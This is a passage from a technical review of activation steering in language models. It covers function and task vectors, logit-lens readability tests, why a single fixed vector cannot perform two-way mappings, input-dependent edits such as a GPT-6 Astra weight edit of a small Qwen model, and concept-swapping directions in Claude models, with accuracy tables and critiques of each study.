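| Make a toxic sentence harmless | 67.2 | 40.5 | 96.2 |

The function vector for sentiment made the model less positive than it was without steering. However, the in-context vectors also improved performance on the functional tasks and more than doubled accuracy at capitalisation. Vectors for broad behaviour can therefore help with exact answers, although function vectors help more.

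The results also depended heavily on how the researchers built and applied the vectors. An in-context vector made from plain pairs of words scored 25.9 per cent on capitalisation, no better than the unsteered model. Putting the same kind of pairs into a question-and-answer format raised the score to the 66.5 per cent in the table. Adding function vectors at two middle layers instead of one earlier layer improved behavioural performance by up to 21 per cent. The comparison between the two methods was uneven, because Brumley and colleagues searched for the best strength for in-context vectors but used function vectors at a fixed strength.

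The in-context vectors in the table achieved high behavioural scores but made the text much more repetitive, and the researchers had to exclude the worst outputs from the scoring. The repetition matters most for toxicity, since a string of repeated words is harmless but not a good rewrite. A different format for the examples kept the text more fluent but had a somewhat weaker effect on behaviour.

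Brumley and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because a few heads carry out a precise task, while broad behaviour depends on more of the network. When they added up the causal effects of the 20 most important heads, the total was high for capitals and low for toxicity, and function vectors worked best on tasks with a high total. Their measure may exaggerate this difference, because it scores heads by how much they raise the probability of one right answer. A positive review can begin in many ways, so a head that makes the whole text more positive could still score poorly.

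### Exact answers from a plain difference of means

Selecting heads isn't necessary for exact answers. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used ordinary difference-of-means vectors on 12 tasks and six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. Each task had eight prompt templates, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". To make a vector, Nadaf ran the model on 15 inputs, first with five worked examples before each and then without them, and subtracted the second run's average last-token activation from the first's. Nadaf then added the vector at the last token of new prompts without examples.

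The table gives average accuracy over the six models, in per cent, and the range of the steered scores.

| Task | No examples | Five examples | Steered | Range when steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 62 | 91 | 96 | 85–100 |
| Past tense | 54 | 96 | 91 | 82–98 |
| English to Spanish | 60 | 87 | 86 | 80–91 |
| Antonym | 38 | 72 | 81 | 74–88 |
| Capital city | 22 | 66 | 67 | 24–98 |
| First letter | 27 | 31 | 63 | 36–78 |
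| Colour of an object | 7 | 31 | 57 | 36–72 |
| Hypernym (apple → fruit) | 11 | 42 | 51 | 9–90 |
| Whole word in capitals | 13 | 66 | 47 | 3–87 |
| Synonym | 16 | 41 | 43 | 14–68 |
| Word spelled backwards | 7 | 22 | 13 | 3–39 |
| Opposite sentiment | 3 | 3 | 11 | 5–20 |

Nadaf uses the same formula that almost always failed on SteerEval's required wording, where it contrasted answers with and without a phrase. Nadaf instead contrasts a model that has just seen a task demonstrated with one that has not, and takes the activation just before the answer. By the averaging argument, the individual answers largely cancel and the shared task remains.

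Plurals and past tenses, which allow only one answer, rank highest, and rewriting a phrase with the opposite sentiment ranks lowest, so the order of the tasks does not match the division between style and precision either. The sentiment result is weak evidence about steering tone, because five worked examples did no better than none. The paper lists string matching as the scoring rule, which would reject many good rewrites. Nadaf also predicted before the experiments that putting words in capitals would score at most 5 per cent, but the vectors reached 41 to 87 per cent in the Llama and Gemma models.

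Several choices make the steered scores look better. Nadaf tried every layer and at least eight strengths for each template and reported the best result, while the unsteered model had no settings to tune. Performance also depended heavily on the template. In the base version of Llama, scores for capitals ranged from 22 per cent with "X's capital city is" to 88 per cent with "country_capital: X →". All the answers were also short, because the model had only three to ten tokens for each.

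The vectors carried over well between templates. In the same model, antonym accuracy was 74 per cent whether the vector and the test used the same template or different ones. Translation into Spanish lost the most, falling from 83 to 66 per cent. The vectors therefore don't depend much on the exact wording of their examples. But every template contains a keyword, such as "capital" or "past tense", that already indicates the task, so these tests cannot show that a vector specifies the task on its own.

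Across the 12 tasks, steered accuracy correlated with the unsteered model's accuracy at 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect the model's existing abilities and do not add new ones.

### When the middle layers do not reveal the answer

A vector could produce an exact answer by strengthening one that the model has already computed but does not output. Nadaf tested for this with the logit lens, which applies the model's last matrix to an activation from an earlier layer to show which tokens the model would predict if the network ended there. Nadaf counted an answer as readable if the right token was among the top ten in more than 10 per cent of cases, and steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10 per cent.

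In 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the answer was readable at some layer and steering worked. In 10, steering worked although the answer was not readable at any layer. In 3, all in Mistral, the answer was readable but steering failed. The most striking case is the capitals task in the base version of Llama, where steering reached 88 per cent with the best template, but the right city was readable at most 5.6 per cent of the time.

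These readings come from the unsteered model. They suggest that in such cases the vector does more than amplify an answer the model was already close to giving. It seems to start a computation that later layers finish. The timing fits this interpretation, because the best layer for adding a vector was typically about 12 layers before the answer first became readable. When Nadaf projected the vectors onto the vocabulary, they usually pointed towards meaningless fragments such as "deo" and "aday", even for tasks with more than 90 per cent accuracy. This result depends on how the vectors are made, however, since those of Todd and colleagues for plurals, past tenses and capitals did promote words of the right type.

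Nadaf also applied the logit lens to steered models. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, steering made the colour of an object readable in 92 per cent of cases, up from 1 per cent. In Llama and Gemma, answers that were hard to read remained so after steering. Nadaf takes this as a sign that the vectors work differently across model families, perhaps by changing attention or the MLPs in Llama and Gemma.

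Some of these cases may have a simpler explanation. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual prediction, so if the answer is the next token, it must be readable there. But steering counts as successful if the answer appears anywhere in the first few tokens of the output, while the lens covers only the next one. If a steered model writes "the city of Paris", steering succeeds even though the lens doesn't find "Paris". Checking whether the unreadable answers tend to come after other words would show how much of the gap this explains.

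Nadaf also tried a stronger reading method, training a small neural network to find the answers in the activations and a second one on scrambled answers to check for guessing. The first network recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 unreadable cases. Three of the other five involved colours, where guessing from a short list of common colours works so well that the check cannot distinguish it from reading. The evidence is therefore good that steering can work even when the logit lens does not show the answer, but weaker that the information is missing from the activations.

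### A pointer to an existing ability

Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a function reference in programming. A program can call a function by its address, without containing a second copy of the code. Similarly, a vector for naming capitals would put the model into roughly the state it reaches after reading examples of the task. The later layers would then look up the capital of whichever country is in the prompt, so the vector would not have to contain any capitals.

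Work on how models learn from examples supports this division of labour. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes the MLPs as decoders that apply the inferred function to a new input. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied small transformers trained to continue sequences from several random processes. It found that task vectors represent how likely each process is, not the statistics needed to continue its sequences.

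If the vector is only a pointer, steering should fail when the model cannot do the task even with examples. Hypernyms offer a good test because the six models differ so much. These are Nadaf's scores, in per cent:

| Model | No examples | Five examples | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 8 | 37 | 41 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 21 | 92 | 90 |
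| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 14 | 88 | 90 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 9 | 12 | 32 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 7 | 12 | 44 |

In Llama and Gemma, steering does about as well as five examples, as the pointer account predicts. The type of task also can't explain the difference between 9 and 90 per cent, because the task is the same in both cases. Mistral fits the account less well, since steering gave two to four times as many right answers as the examples did. A model can evidently have an ability that five examples do not bring out.

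Llama's low score doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, either. Steering reached 40 per cent with the template "hypernym(X) =" but no more than 14 with any other, so the model can apparently produce more correct hypernyms than its average score reflects. Nadaf's steered and unsteered scores also come from the same prompts and the same string matching, so a template or scoring rule that keeps correct answers from being counted would lower both scores and strengthen the correlation between them.

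Steering can fail even when the model can already do the task. The base version of Llama put whole words in capitals 86 per cent of the time after five examples, but only 41 per cent of the time with steering. The vector captured only part of what the examples conveyed.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested the pointer account more directly by switching off parts of the circuit that carries out a task. The task was to complete patterns of arbitrary tokens in which the third token repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Earlier research had identified three groups of attention heads for this task. One group turns the tokens into abstract positions, another works out which position comes next, and a third, the retrieval heads, fetches the token at that position.

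Wessel made a function vector for each rule and added it to Gemma 2 2B at 25 times its original length. The test prompts contained only the first two tokens of a pattern, so they didn't indicate the rule. The table shows the percentage of the time that the model then followed the rule.

| Condition | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1 | 11 |
| Function vector | 86 | 89 |
| Function vector, heads that work out the position switched off | 65 | 89 |
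| Function vector, retrieval heads switched off | 13 | 29 |

The vector replaced most of the work of the heads that infer the rule, but it could not replace the heads that fetch the token. The tokens were arbitrary and changed from prompt to prompt, so the vector could not have contained the answer. This is the clearest evidence that a fixed vector can select a computation that the model then performs on the input.

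The experiment is also close to the name-copying task with Anna and Ben, since the vector determines which of two tokens the model copies. But a given vector always makes the model copy the token in the same position, while the right name in that task may come first or second.

A function vector depends on the form of the question as well as the task. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, made function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, from open questions in English, open questions in another language and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, vectors from open questions were almost perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors for different relations from the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. The form of the question therefore affected the vector's direction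 much more than the relation did.

The examples used to make a vector affected what the model wrote. One prompt mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". An antonym vector made from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector made from French examples mostly promoted the beginnings of French words, and one made from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points.

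Opiełka and colleagues also built vectors from heads whose output for a relation stays similar across formats. These vectors raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whatever the format of the examples, but they gave smaller gains when the formats matched and had little effect on prompts without examples. So the heads that represent the relation most consistently are mostly different from those that make the model act on it. Nadaf's vectors probably transferred between templates because the templates differ in wording but all call for a short open answer.

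Some of the improvement from a function vector may therefore come from getting the model to answer in the right form. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) separates this effect from finding the right answer in models that answer questions about images. With one trained vector, the correct answer was the most probable of the possible answers for a larger share of prompts, an increase of 10 to 14 percentage points on two datasets. But with that vector alone, the model wrote the correct answer for only 0.3 per cent of prompts on one dataset and 10.5 per cent on the other. The most probable next token was usually not an answer. Adding a second vector that made the model start with an answer brought most of the improvement into the output.

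The same thing could explain part of Nadaf's results. The base version of Llama scored only 8 per cent on capitals without steering, although prompts such as "The capital of X is" make the task clear. The model probably knew far more capitals than that, since it reached 84 per cent with five examples. The vector may have helped mainly by making the model give the name straight away. Wessel's experiment avoids this problem because the two rules require the same form of answer and the prompt does not indicate which one applies.

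### Differences between models

Most of these experiments cover a handful of models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested task vectors and function vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation between English and four other languages. The study compared each model's accuracy under steering with its accuracy when prompted with five examples. The table shows the percentage of model and task combinations in which steering recovered at least a given share of the five-example accuracy.

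| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90 per cent | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, original settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

The best settings come from a search over every layer, eight strengths and eight choices for the number of heads, so the second row is an optimistic estimate. Even with these settings, function vectors recovered less than half of the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of cases. The pointer account can explain failures where a model lacks the ability, but these scores are relative to the model's own accuracy with examples, so in many of the failures the model could do the task but the vector did not make it do so.

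One reason is that information about a task is sometimes spread over many more heads than Todd and colleagues assumed. For capitals in Mistral 7B, the function vector had no effect until it included 128 of the model's 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Translation out of English also needed more heads than translation into English. Nadaf's vectors avoid this problem because they use the whole activation, yet reached only 24 to 27 per cent on capitals in the two Mistral models. Five examples did even worse there, so using too few heads cannot be the whole explanation.

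Further training has an inconsistent effect. Instruction tuning raised Nadaf's steered scores by an average of 21 percentage points in Llama, 9 in Gemma and 7 in Mistral. Da Silva and colleagues also found that function vectors worked better in models with further training, but task vectors worked worse in those models. Task vectors were more dependable in large models, and all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters responded reasonably well to them. The researchers also compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes and other design choices, but found no clear pattern that predicts which models a vector can steer.

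## Mappings that one fixed vector cannot carry, and methods that adapt to the input

Separate task vectors can make a model turn "a" into "A" or "A" into "a". When a single vector has to do both, an early Llama model gets the letter right but picks the case almost at random, although it makes no mistakes when the prompt contains examples. A single vector does much better on antonyms, even though they also require mapping in both directions. A simplified model gives a mathematical explanation of the failure, but it fits real models only in part. The explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to make the size of the push depend on the activation. An edit of this kind can swap two answers while pushing along one direction, and researchers at Anthropic have used one to make Claude models answer questions about France as if they were about China.

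### A task vector as one combined example

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like a single worked example that combines all the examples in the prompt it came from. They call this the linear combination conjecture, and they base it on a simplified transformer with no MLPs and no softmax in its attention. Each prompt contains pairs of vectors (x_i, y_i) that satisfy y_i = W x_i for some matrix W, followed by a new x for which the model must predict y. W changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the pairs.

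In earlier theoretical work, on which Dong and colleagues build, the best one-layer model of this type makes the following prediction, apart from a constant factor:

ŷ = Σ y_i (x_i · x)

The prediction is a weighted sum of the example answers y_i, with more weight on answers whose inputs x_i resemble the new input x. Multiplying x by the matrix Σ y_i x_iᵀ gives the same result. The entry in row r and column c of y_i x_iᵀ is the r-th number of y_i times the c-th number of x_i.

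Dong and colleagues then placed an arrow token between each x and its y, as in "hot → cold". They proved that the training loss has solutions in which the arrow's activation holds two weighted sums over the examples:

x̄ = Σ β_i x_i and ȳ = Σ β_i y_i

If a researcher copies this activation into a prompt without examples, the model has only one pair to work from, and its matrix is ȳ x̄ᵀ. This matrix has rank one, so every output is a multiple of ȳ.

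Suppose (1, 0) stands for lower case and (0, 1) for upper case, and the task is to swap them. One example changes lower case to upper case, and another does the reverse.

| What the model works from | Rows of the matrix | Output for lower case | Output for upper case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example only | (0, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Both examples, kept apart | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
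| Both examples, added into one | (1, 1), (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

When the examples are kept separate, the matrix has rank two and swaps upper and lower case correctly. Adding them into one example makes the output half lower case and half upper case for every input.

Other weights would not help. If a rank-one matrix sends x to y and y to x, both are multiples of the same vector, so y = kx for some number k. Applying the matrix twice multiplies x by k², but it must also return x, so k is 1 or −1. The only two-way mappings a rank-one matrix can perform are therefore copying its input (y = x) and negating it (y = −x).

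### Two-way mappings in Llama

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on a real model by combining ordinary tasks with their inverses. A prompt might show "a → A, B → b, c → C" and then ask for "D →". Each input still has exactly one right answer. The table gives Llama-7B's accuracy in per cent with either ten examples in the prompt or a task vector in their place.

| Pair | Vector, first to second | Vector, second to first | Examples, both ways | Vector, both ways |
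|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower and upper case | 91 | 99 | 100 | 55 |
| English and French | 84 | 70 | 54 | 35 |
| English and Spanish | 88 | 75 | 64 | 43 |
| "go" and "going" | 95 | 97 | 80 | 41 |
| "go" and "went" | 91 | 96 | 52 | 33 |
| "dog" and "dogs" | 78 | 89 | 76 | 51 |
| Antonyms | | | 83 | 73 |
| Copying a letter | | | 100 | 98 |

The letters are the clearest case because the model is perfect with examples and close to guessing with the vector. Dong and colleagues found that, with the vector, it could choose the right letter but not the right case, much like the last row of the matrix example. Several other pairs are hard for the model even with examples, and it reached only 52 per cent on "go" and "went". But difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop. On the six pairs in the table that are neither copies nor antonyms, accuracy with the vector was between 51 and 67 per cent of accuracy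 with examples. On the corresponding one-way tasks, it was at least 84 per cent.

The theory allows both exceptions, copying and antonyms, if antonyms count as negation. That reading is generous because it requires the model to represent "happy" and "sad" as roughly opposite vectors. Word embeddings of antonyms tend to be similar, since the words occur in similar contexts. A simpler explanation is that "copy" and "give the opposite" are each a single instruction that works for either word in a pair. The model doesn't have to work out which word of the pair it has been given, as it does when switching between "go" and "going".

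### How far the proof carries over

The proof covers models with linear attention, but real models have a softmax, MLPs and much stored knowledge. Dong and colleagues found signs that the vector forms in Llama as the theory describes. They used gradients to measure how tokens influence one another, and found that the example answers all influenced the final arrow token at layer 12, just before the layer where inserting the vector worked best. This supports the first half of the conjecture, that the vector blends the examples.

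The second half, about what the model then does with the blend, can't be literally true of Llama. If every output were a multiple of one vector, "A" and "B" would have to lie along one line, and the model could not turn "a" into "A" and "b" into "B" with the same task vector either. Yet it did so 91 per cent of the time. The letter's identity must therefore come from the input and the model's own circuits, as the pointer account of function vectors suggests. The rank-one limit more plausibly applies to what the vector itself has to specify, which in this task is the direction of the change.

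Even that part may be explainable without linear algebra. Someone who has seen only "a → A" can't know that "B" should become "b", so a single example of a two-way task is ambiguous however the model processes it. If a task vector carries about as much information as one example, it should fail on two-way tasks.

The results from Llama-13B fit that idea only loosely. On knowledge questions, the vector scored 68.8 per cent, about the same as a prompt with one example (69.5). On grammatical tasks such as plurals, the vector scored 85.2 and the one-example prompt 56.2, so a blend of ten examples can work much better than one real example. On the two-way tasks, the vector had a small advantage, 50.7 to 44.8.

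Dong and colleagues also tried to overcome the limit by inserting several task vectors, one at each arrow of a prompt that already contained examples. In the theory, each vector acts as another example. With four examples in the prompt, accuracy on two-way tasks was 67.2 per cent without vectors, 70.4 per cent with one and 72.5 per cent with one at every arrow. The extra vectors improved accuracy over a single vector, as predicted, but the gain was hardly larger than the variation between repeated runs.

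### Letting the activation set the strength

The example of Paris and Tokyo, in which a constant shift in the logits could not exchange two answers, shows what has to change. Let z be the gap between the logits of Paris and Tokyo, and let steering push along a direction that raises the gap by 1 for each unit of strength. A fixed vector adds a constant b to the gap. Suppose that the strength is kz + b instead, so that it depends on the gap already there. The new gap is then

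(1 + k)z + b

| Rule for the strength | Gap for France (was 3) | Gap for Japan (was −3) | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0, b = 4 | 7 | 1 | Paris, Paris |
| k = −1, b = 4 | 4 | 4 | Paris, Paris |
| k = −2, b = 0 | −3 | 3 | Tokyo, Paris |

The first row is an ordinary steering vector. The second row brings every input to the same level, as Stolfo and colleagues did for format rules. The third exchanges the answers. All three push along the same direction, so a fixed vector's constant strength, not its direction, prevents it from exchanging the answers.

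The general form of the edit is

h′ = h + (w · h + b)v

where v is the direction of the push and w is a second vector, which measures the activation to determine the strength. The part of the edit that depends on h is a rank-one matrix, v wᵀ. It can still perform an exchange, because steering adds it to the existing activation and doesn't replace the activation with it. In the upper-case example, the exchange matrix is the identity matrix minus a rank-one matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

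The best evidence on exact targets comes from Heyman and Vandeputte's format tests, where varying the strength along one direction succeeded far more often than using a fixed trained vector at the same layer. But format rules require a stronger push at some tokens than at others, not an exchange of answers, and even a rough measurement of the activation may be enough to vary the push.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model

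In November 2026, a widely read experiment on editing weights turned out to be a case of steering with variable strength. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, and Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

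Takehi and colleagues present this as the start of a new practice in which language models reason about other networks' weights and rewrite them directly. Zhi Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) disagree. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, they showed that the edit is equivalent to pushing the activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the activations.

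The equivalence follows from where Astra made the change. An MLP ends by multiplying the responses of its units, a, by an output matrix M, and adds the result to the residual stream. If someone adds a rank-one matrix v wᵀ to M, the output becomes

(M + v wᵀ)a = Ma + (w · a)v

The new term is a steering vector v with strength w · a. The edit is now part of the weights, so nobody has to intervene while the model runs.

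Astra also found the direction much as a steering researcher would. The prompt had mentioned that the small model might be getting stuck in loops, but not how to stop it. Astra confirmed the problem from the model's answers. It then wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, used them to build a direction that isolates looping, and chose where in the network to apply it.

Zhi Wang and colleagues kept this direction and trained only the vector that sets its strength, which they call a sensing vector. This improved the edit further, so part of the remaining gain came from adjusting when and how strongly to apply the direction. They also found that the short synthetic texts gave a much better direction than the small model's real answers. One reason may be that the synthetic texts differ in little except repetition, so averaging has fewer other differences to remove.

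One edit raised a small model's score for exact answers to mathematical problems by 40 points, but it supplied no mathematics. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that the model was not bad at mathematics as such. It tended to get stuck in a loop after about 32,000 tokens, and so failed any problem that needed a longer answer. Takehi and colleagues report that the same edit tripled the model's score on IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, although nothing in the edit concerned those instructions. A looping answer fails almost any test, so steering can greatly raise scores for exact answers by correcting a broad fault such as looping.

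### Affine maps, low-rank edits and switches

An affine map removes the restriction to a single direction:

h′ = Wh + b

Each number in the new activation can now depend on every number in the old one. Such a map can swap many pairs of answers at once, and could even map countries to randomly chosen colours. If the activations for fifty countries are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, some matrix sends each country to whichever colour the experimenter picked. A fixed vector can't do this because it moves every country by the same amount.

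The drawback is that W has many coefficients to estimate. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, W has about 16.8 million entries, and fifty examples leave almost all of them undetermined. Many different matrices would fit the fifty countries perfectly but give different results on everything else the model might read. Researchers can favour small coefficients to reduce this problem, but they then have to check that the map doesn't change how the model handles ordinary text.

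The strongest evidence that a matrix can produce exact answers comes from an experiment by Wu, Hu and Zhang. A trained matrix let a model follow a letter from person to person. The answers depended on the names in each prompt, so the model still had to look them up. The experiment shows that a matrix can bring out a precise computation, but not that it can store new facts.

A low-rank edit lies between the two, with r directions that each have their own variable strength:

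h′ = h + Σ (over k = 1 to r) (w_k · h + b_k)v_k

Representation finetuning trains an edit of this kind on the activations and leaves the model's weights unchanged. With r = 4 and 4,096 numbers per token, the edit has about 33,000 values to train at each place it applies. It can respond to four separate features of the input. An arbitrary mapping of fifty countries would generally need more, since an edit limited to four directions can't map fifty independent activations to fifty unrelated targets.

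LoRA adds a low-rank matrix to the weight matrices instead of adding a fixed vector to the activations. If it changes W_QK, the amount it adds to the attention score between two tokens can depend on both of them. A fixed vector added at every position can't easily do this, so LoRA is better suited to tasks such as choosing between Anna and Ben.

There is little evidence that methods that adapt to the input do better specifically on exact targets. LoRA's lead over the early steering vectors on AxBench isn't enough to show this, because most of the concepts there are neither clearly broad nor clearly exact. Two-way mappings would be a clearer test, because a fixed vector fails on them for a known reason that doesn't apply to low-rank edits.

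Conditional steering adds a switch. It uses a vector c to test the activation and adds the steering vector only if the result exceeds a threshold θ:

h′ = h + αv if h · c > θ, and h′ = h otherwise

Steering only when a condition is met can leave unrelated prompts unchanged, whereas an affine map usually alters them. A condition could also help with a required word, provided the activation indicates that the word would fit and hasn't appeared yet. With two conditions, a researcher could apply the upper-case vector to lower-case letters and the lower-case vector to upper-case ones. Those vectors scored 91 and 99 per cent on their own tasks in Llama-7B, so choosing between them perfectly would bring the two-way task to about 95 per cent, compared with 55 for the single vector. Telling upper from lower case is easy, but for other mappings the condition may be as hard to find as the answer.

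### Facts and the neurons that recall them

Models already contain something like conditional steering, because each MLP neuron adds its stored vector only to the extent that it responds to the activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026) call this a context-gated steering vector in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons by looking at what makes them respond and what they add to the output. These neurons' vectors steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did, without training or labelled examples. That result is about behaviour, so it is little evidence about exact answers.

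*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes "John" in response to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron adds the same vector both times, and the vector is useful because it appears in those contexts and not elsewhere. A researcher who extracted the vector and added it at every token would promote "John" everywhere, whether or not it is the answer.

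Recalling a fact usually involves several such neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that the model reaches facts by several paths, and that many neurons usually have to be changed before it gets a fact wrong. The neurons on these paths tend to represent concepts related to the fact, so the fact is spread across them but still readable. Similarly, the companion study found that most of the methods it tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it.

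These findings suggest why Bas and Novak's vectors for public figures might have changed an answer's style without changing its facts. Marie Curie's biography consists of many separate associations, each of which depends on neurons responding to a particular question. A vector averaged over answers about her can make the model more likely to mention radium, but it doesn't set the conditions under which each neuron should respond. If so, it should be easier to change which subject the model takes a question to be about than to change its answers about that subject one at a time.

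### Replacing one concept with another

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found a direction for every token in the vocabulary at each layer of Anthropic's Claude models. They measured how a small change to an activation affects the model's predictions at that position and all later ones, then averaged the result over a thousand prompts. Pushing an activation along the direction for "France" generally makes the model more likely to mention France at some point, but doesn't force it to output the word next.

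To replace one concept with another, they exchanged the amounts of the two directions in the activation. If v_s is the direction for the source concept, v_t the direction for the target, and c_s and c_t the amounts of each, the edit is

h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

This edit also pushes the activation along one fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the activation. When the activation contains neither concept, both amounts are close to zero and the edit changes almost nothing. Swapping s and t leaves the formula unchanged, so the same edit turns France into China and China into France, which a fixed vector can't do.

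The researchers applied the edit at every token across a band of middle layers. When they replaced France with China, the model gave Beijing as the capital of France, Chinese as its language and Asia as its continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also reports that it gave the yuan as the currency. So replacing a concept does change factual answers, and the same edit produces a different exact answer to each question. A vector that only promoted "Beijing" would have produced only one of these answers. As with function vectors, the model's own circuits supply the answers, but here the edit changes the input to the task rather than the task itself.

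The France example is one of the better cases. Gurnee and colleagues also tested months, animals and number words. In each category, they used four questions and every ordered pair of four items. The answer that fitted the new concept became the model's first choice in 76 of 192 trials (40 per cent). Countries worked best and number words worst. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or its representation of them may not match the directions for the number tokens.

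The method did better with concepts that the model had to infer. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never mentions a spider, but replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 prompts of this kind, the edit produced the matching answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The edit might have worked only because the direction for "ant" already contained some of "6". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two edits took effect. Replacing the animal took effect earlier, by about a sixth of the network's depth, as expected if the model uses the animal to look up the number of legs.

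In another test, the researchers computed a difference-of-means vector for each inferred concept, such as China, by averaging the activations over prompts that imply it and subtracting the average over all the concepts. They then split the vector into a small part, built from at most 25 token directions, and the remainder. The small part typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance. Swapping concepts along the small part changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 prompts, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When the researchers also stopped the remainder from altering the concept's token directions in later layers, it changed the answer in only 6 per cent. Most of the vector therefore did little to change the answer. Gao and colleagues also found that a small part of a steering vector produced nearly all of its effect on answer letters.

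In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues changed a model's specific answers but not the language it wrote in, which reverses the usual pattern of steering changing broad properties more easily than exact outputs. They gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the token direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read the question. The model then identified the passage's language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers conclude that the model uses these token directions to report a concept or reason with it, and that it continues a text by other means.

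This makes the France result a little puzzling, because the model can recall a single fact without its most active token directions. Anthropic reports that when researchers removed the ten most active directions at each position, excluding those for words the model was about to say, simple recall largely survived, while multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. Removing "France" evidently doesn't stop the model from recalling Paris, yet inserting "China" often changes the answer. Several parallel paths to a fact, of the kind that Shone and Dunlap describe, would produce this pattern. The remaining paths can still give the old answer when nothing competes with it, but the inserted concept sometimes outweighs them.

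The edit doesn't always succeed, and it failed mostly where the original concept was weak in the activation. The formula explains at least part of this. It sets the edit's strength to the difference between the two amounts, so the edit is weak when the original concept is weak, even if the model also represents that concept in another form that the edit doesn't change. When Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength, the number of successful trials rose from 76 to 101.

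## What happens when vectors are made stronger or combined

Making a vector stronger can make a text more cheerful, up to a point, but it doesn't reliably produce one particular word. It also makes related words more likely, and some of them may gain more than the intended word. Extra strength does sometimes help with exact outputs, as when doubling the strength of the edit that exchanges two concepts gave more right answers. Beyond a moderate strength, the model's answers start to stray from the question, include invented facts and become repetitive. Adding several vectors at once often does similar damage. Some trained vectors switch from one task to another as their strength changes, which has reopened the dispute over whether models represent concepts as directions.

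### Competition between related words

Suppose that steering adds αm_t to the logit of each token t, so m_t is the push that the token receives per unit of strength. If the token's probability without steering is p_t, its probability with steering is

p_t(α) = p_t e^(αm_t) / Σ (over all tokens s) p_s e^(αm_s)

Token t's probability rises with α only while its push, m_t, exceeds the average push, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. That average rises as strongly pushed tokens become more likely. A typical cheerful word therefore gains probability at first and then loses it to words with a larger push, and only the token with the largest push keeps gaining.

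The table gives an invented example with three cheerful words. The numbers are probabilities in per cent.

| Strength | Other words (push 0) | "happy" (push 1) | "hooray" (push 2) | "joyful" (push 3) | Cheerful words together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 2 | 53 | 44 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 47 |
| 4 | 4 | 24 | 1.3 | 71 | 96 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 99 | 99.99 |

The probability of "hooray" never rises above 1.4 per cent at any strength, although the vector pushes it harder than "happy". The combined probability of the cheerful words rises to nearly 100 per cent. Turning up the strength can therefore make a text cheerful, but it can't make the model choose "hooray" unless the vector pushes that word hardest.

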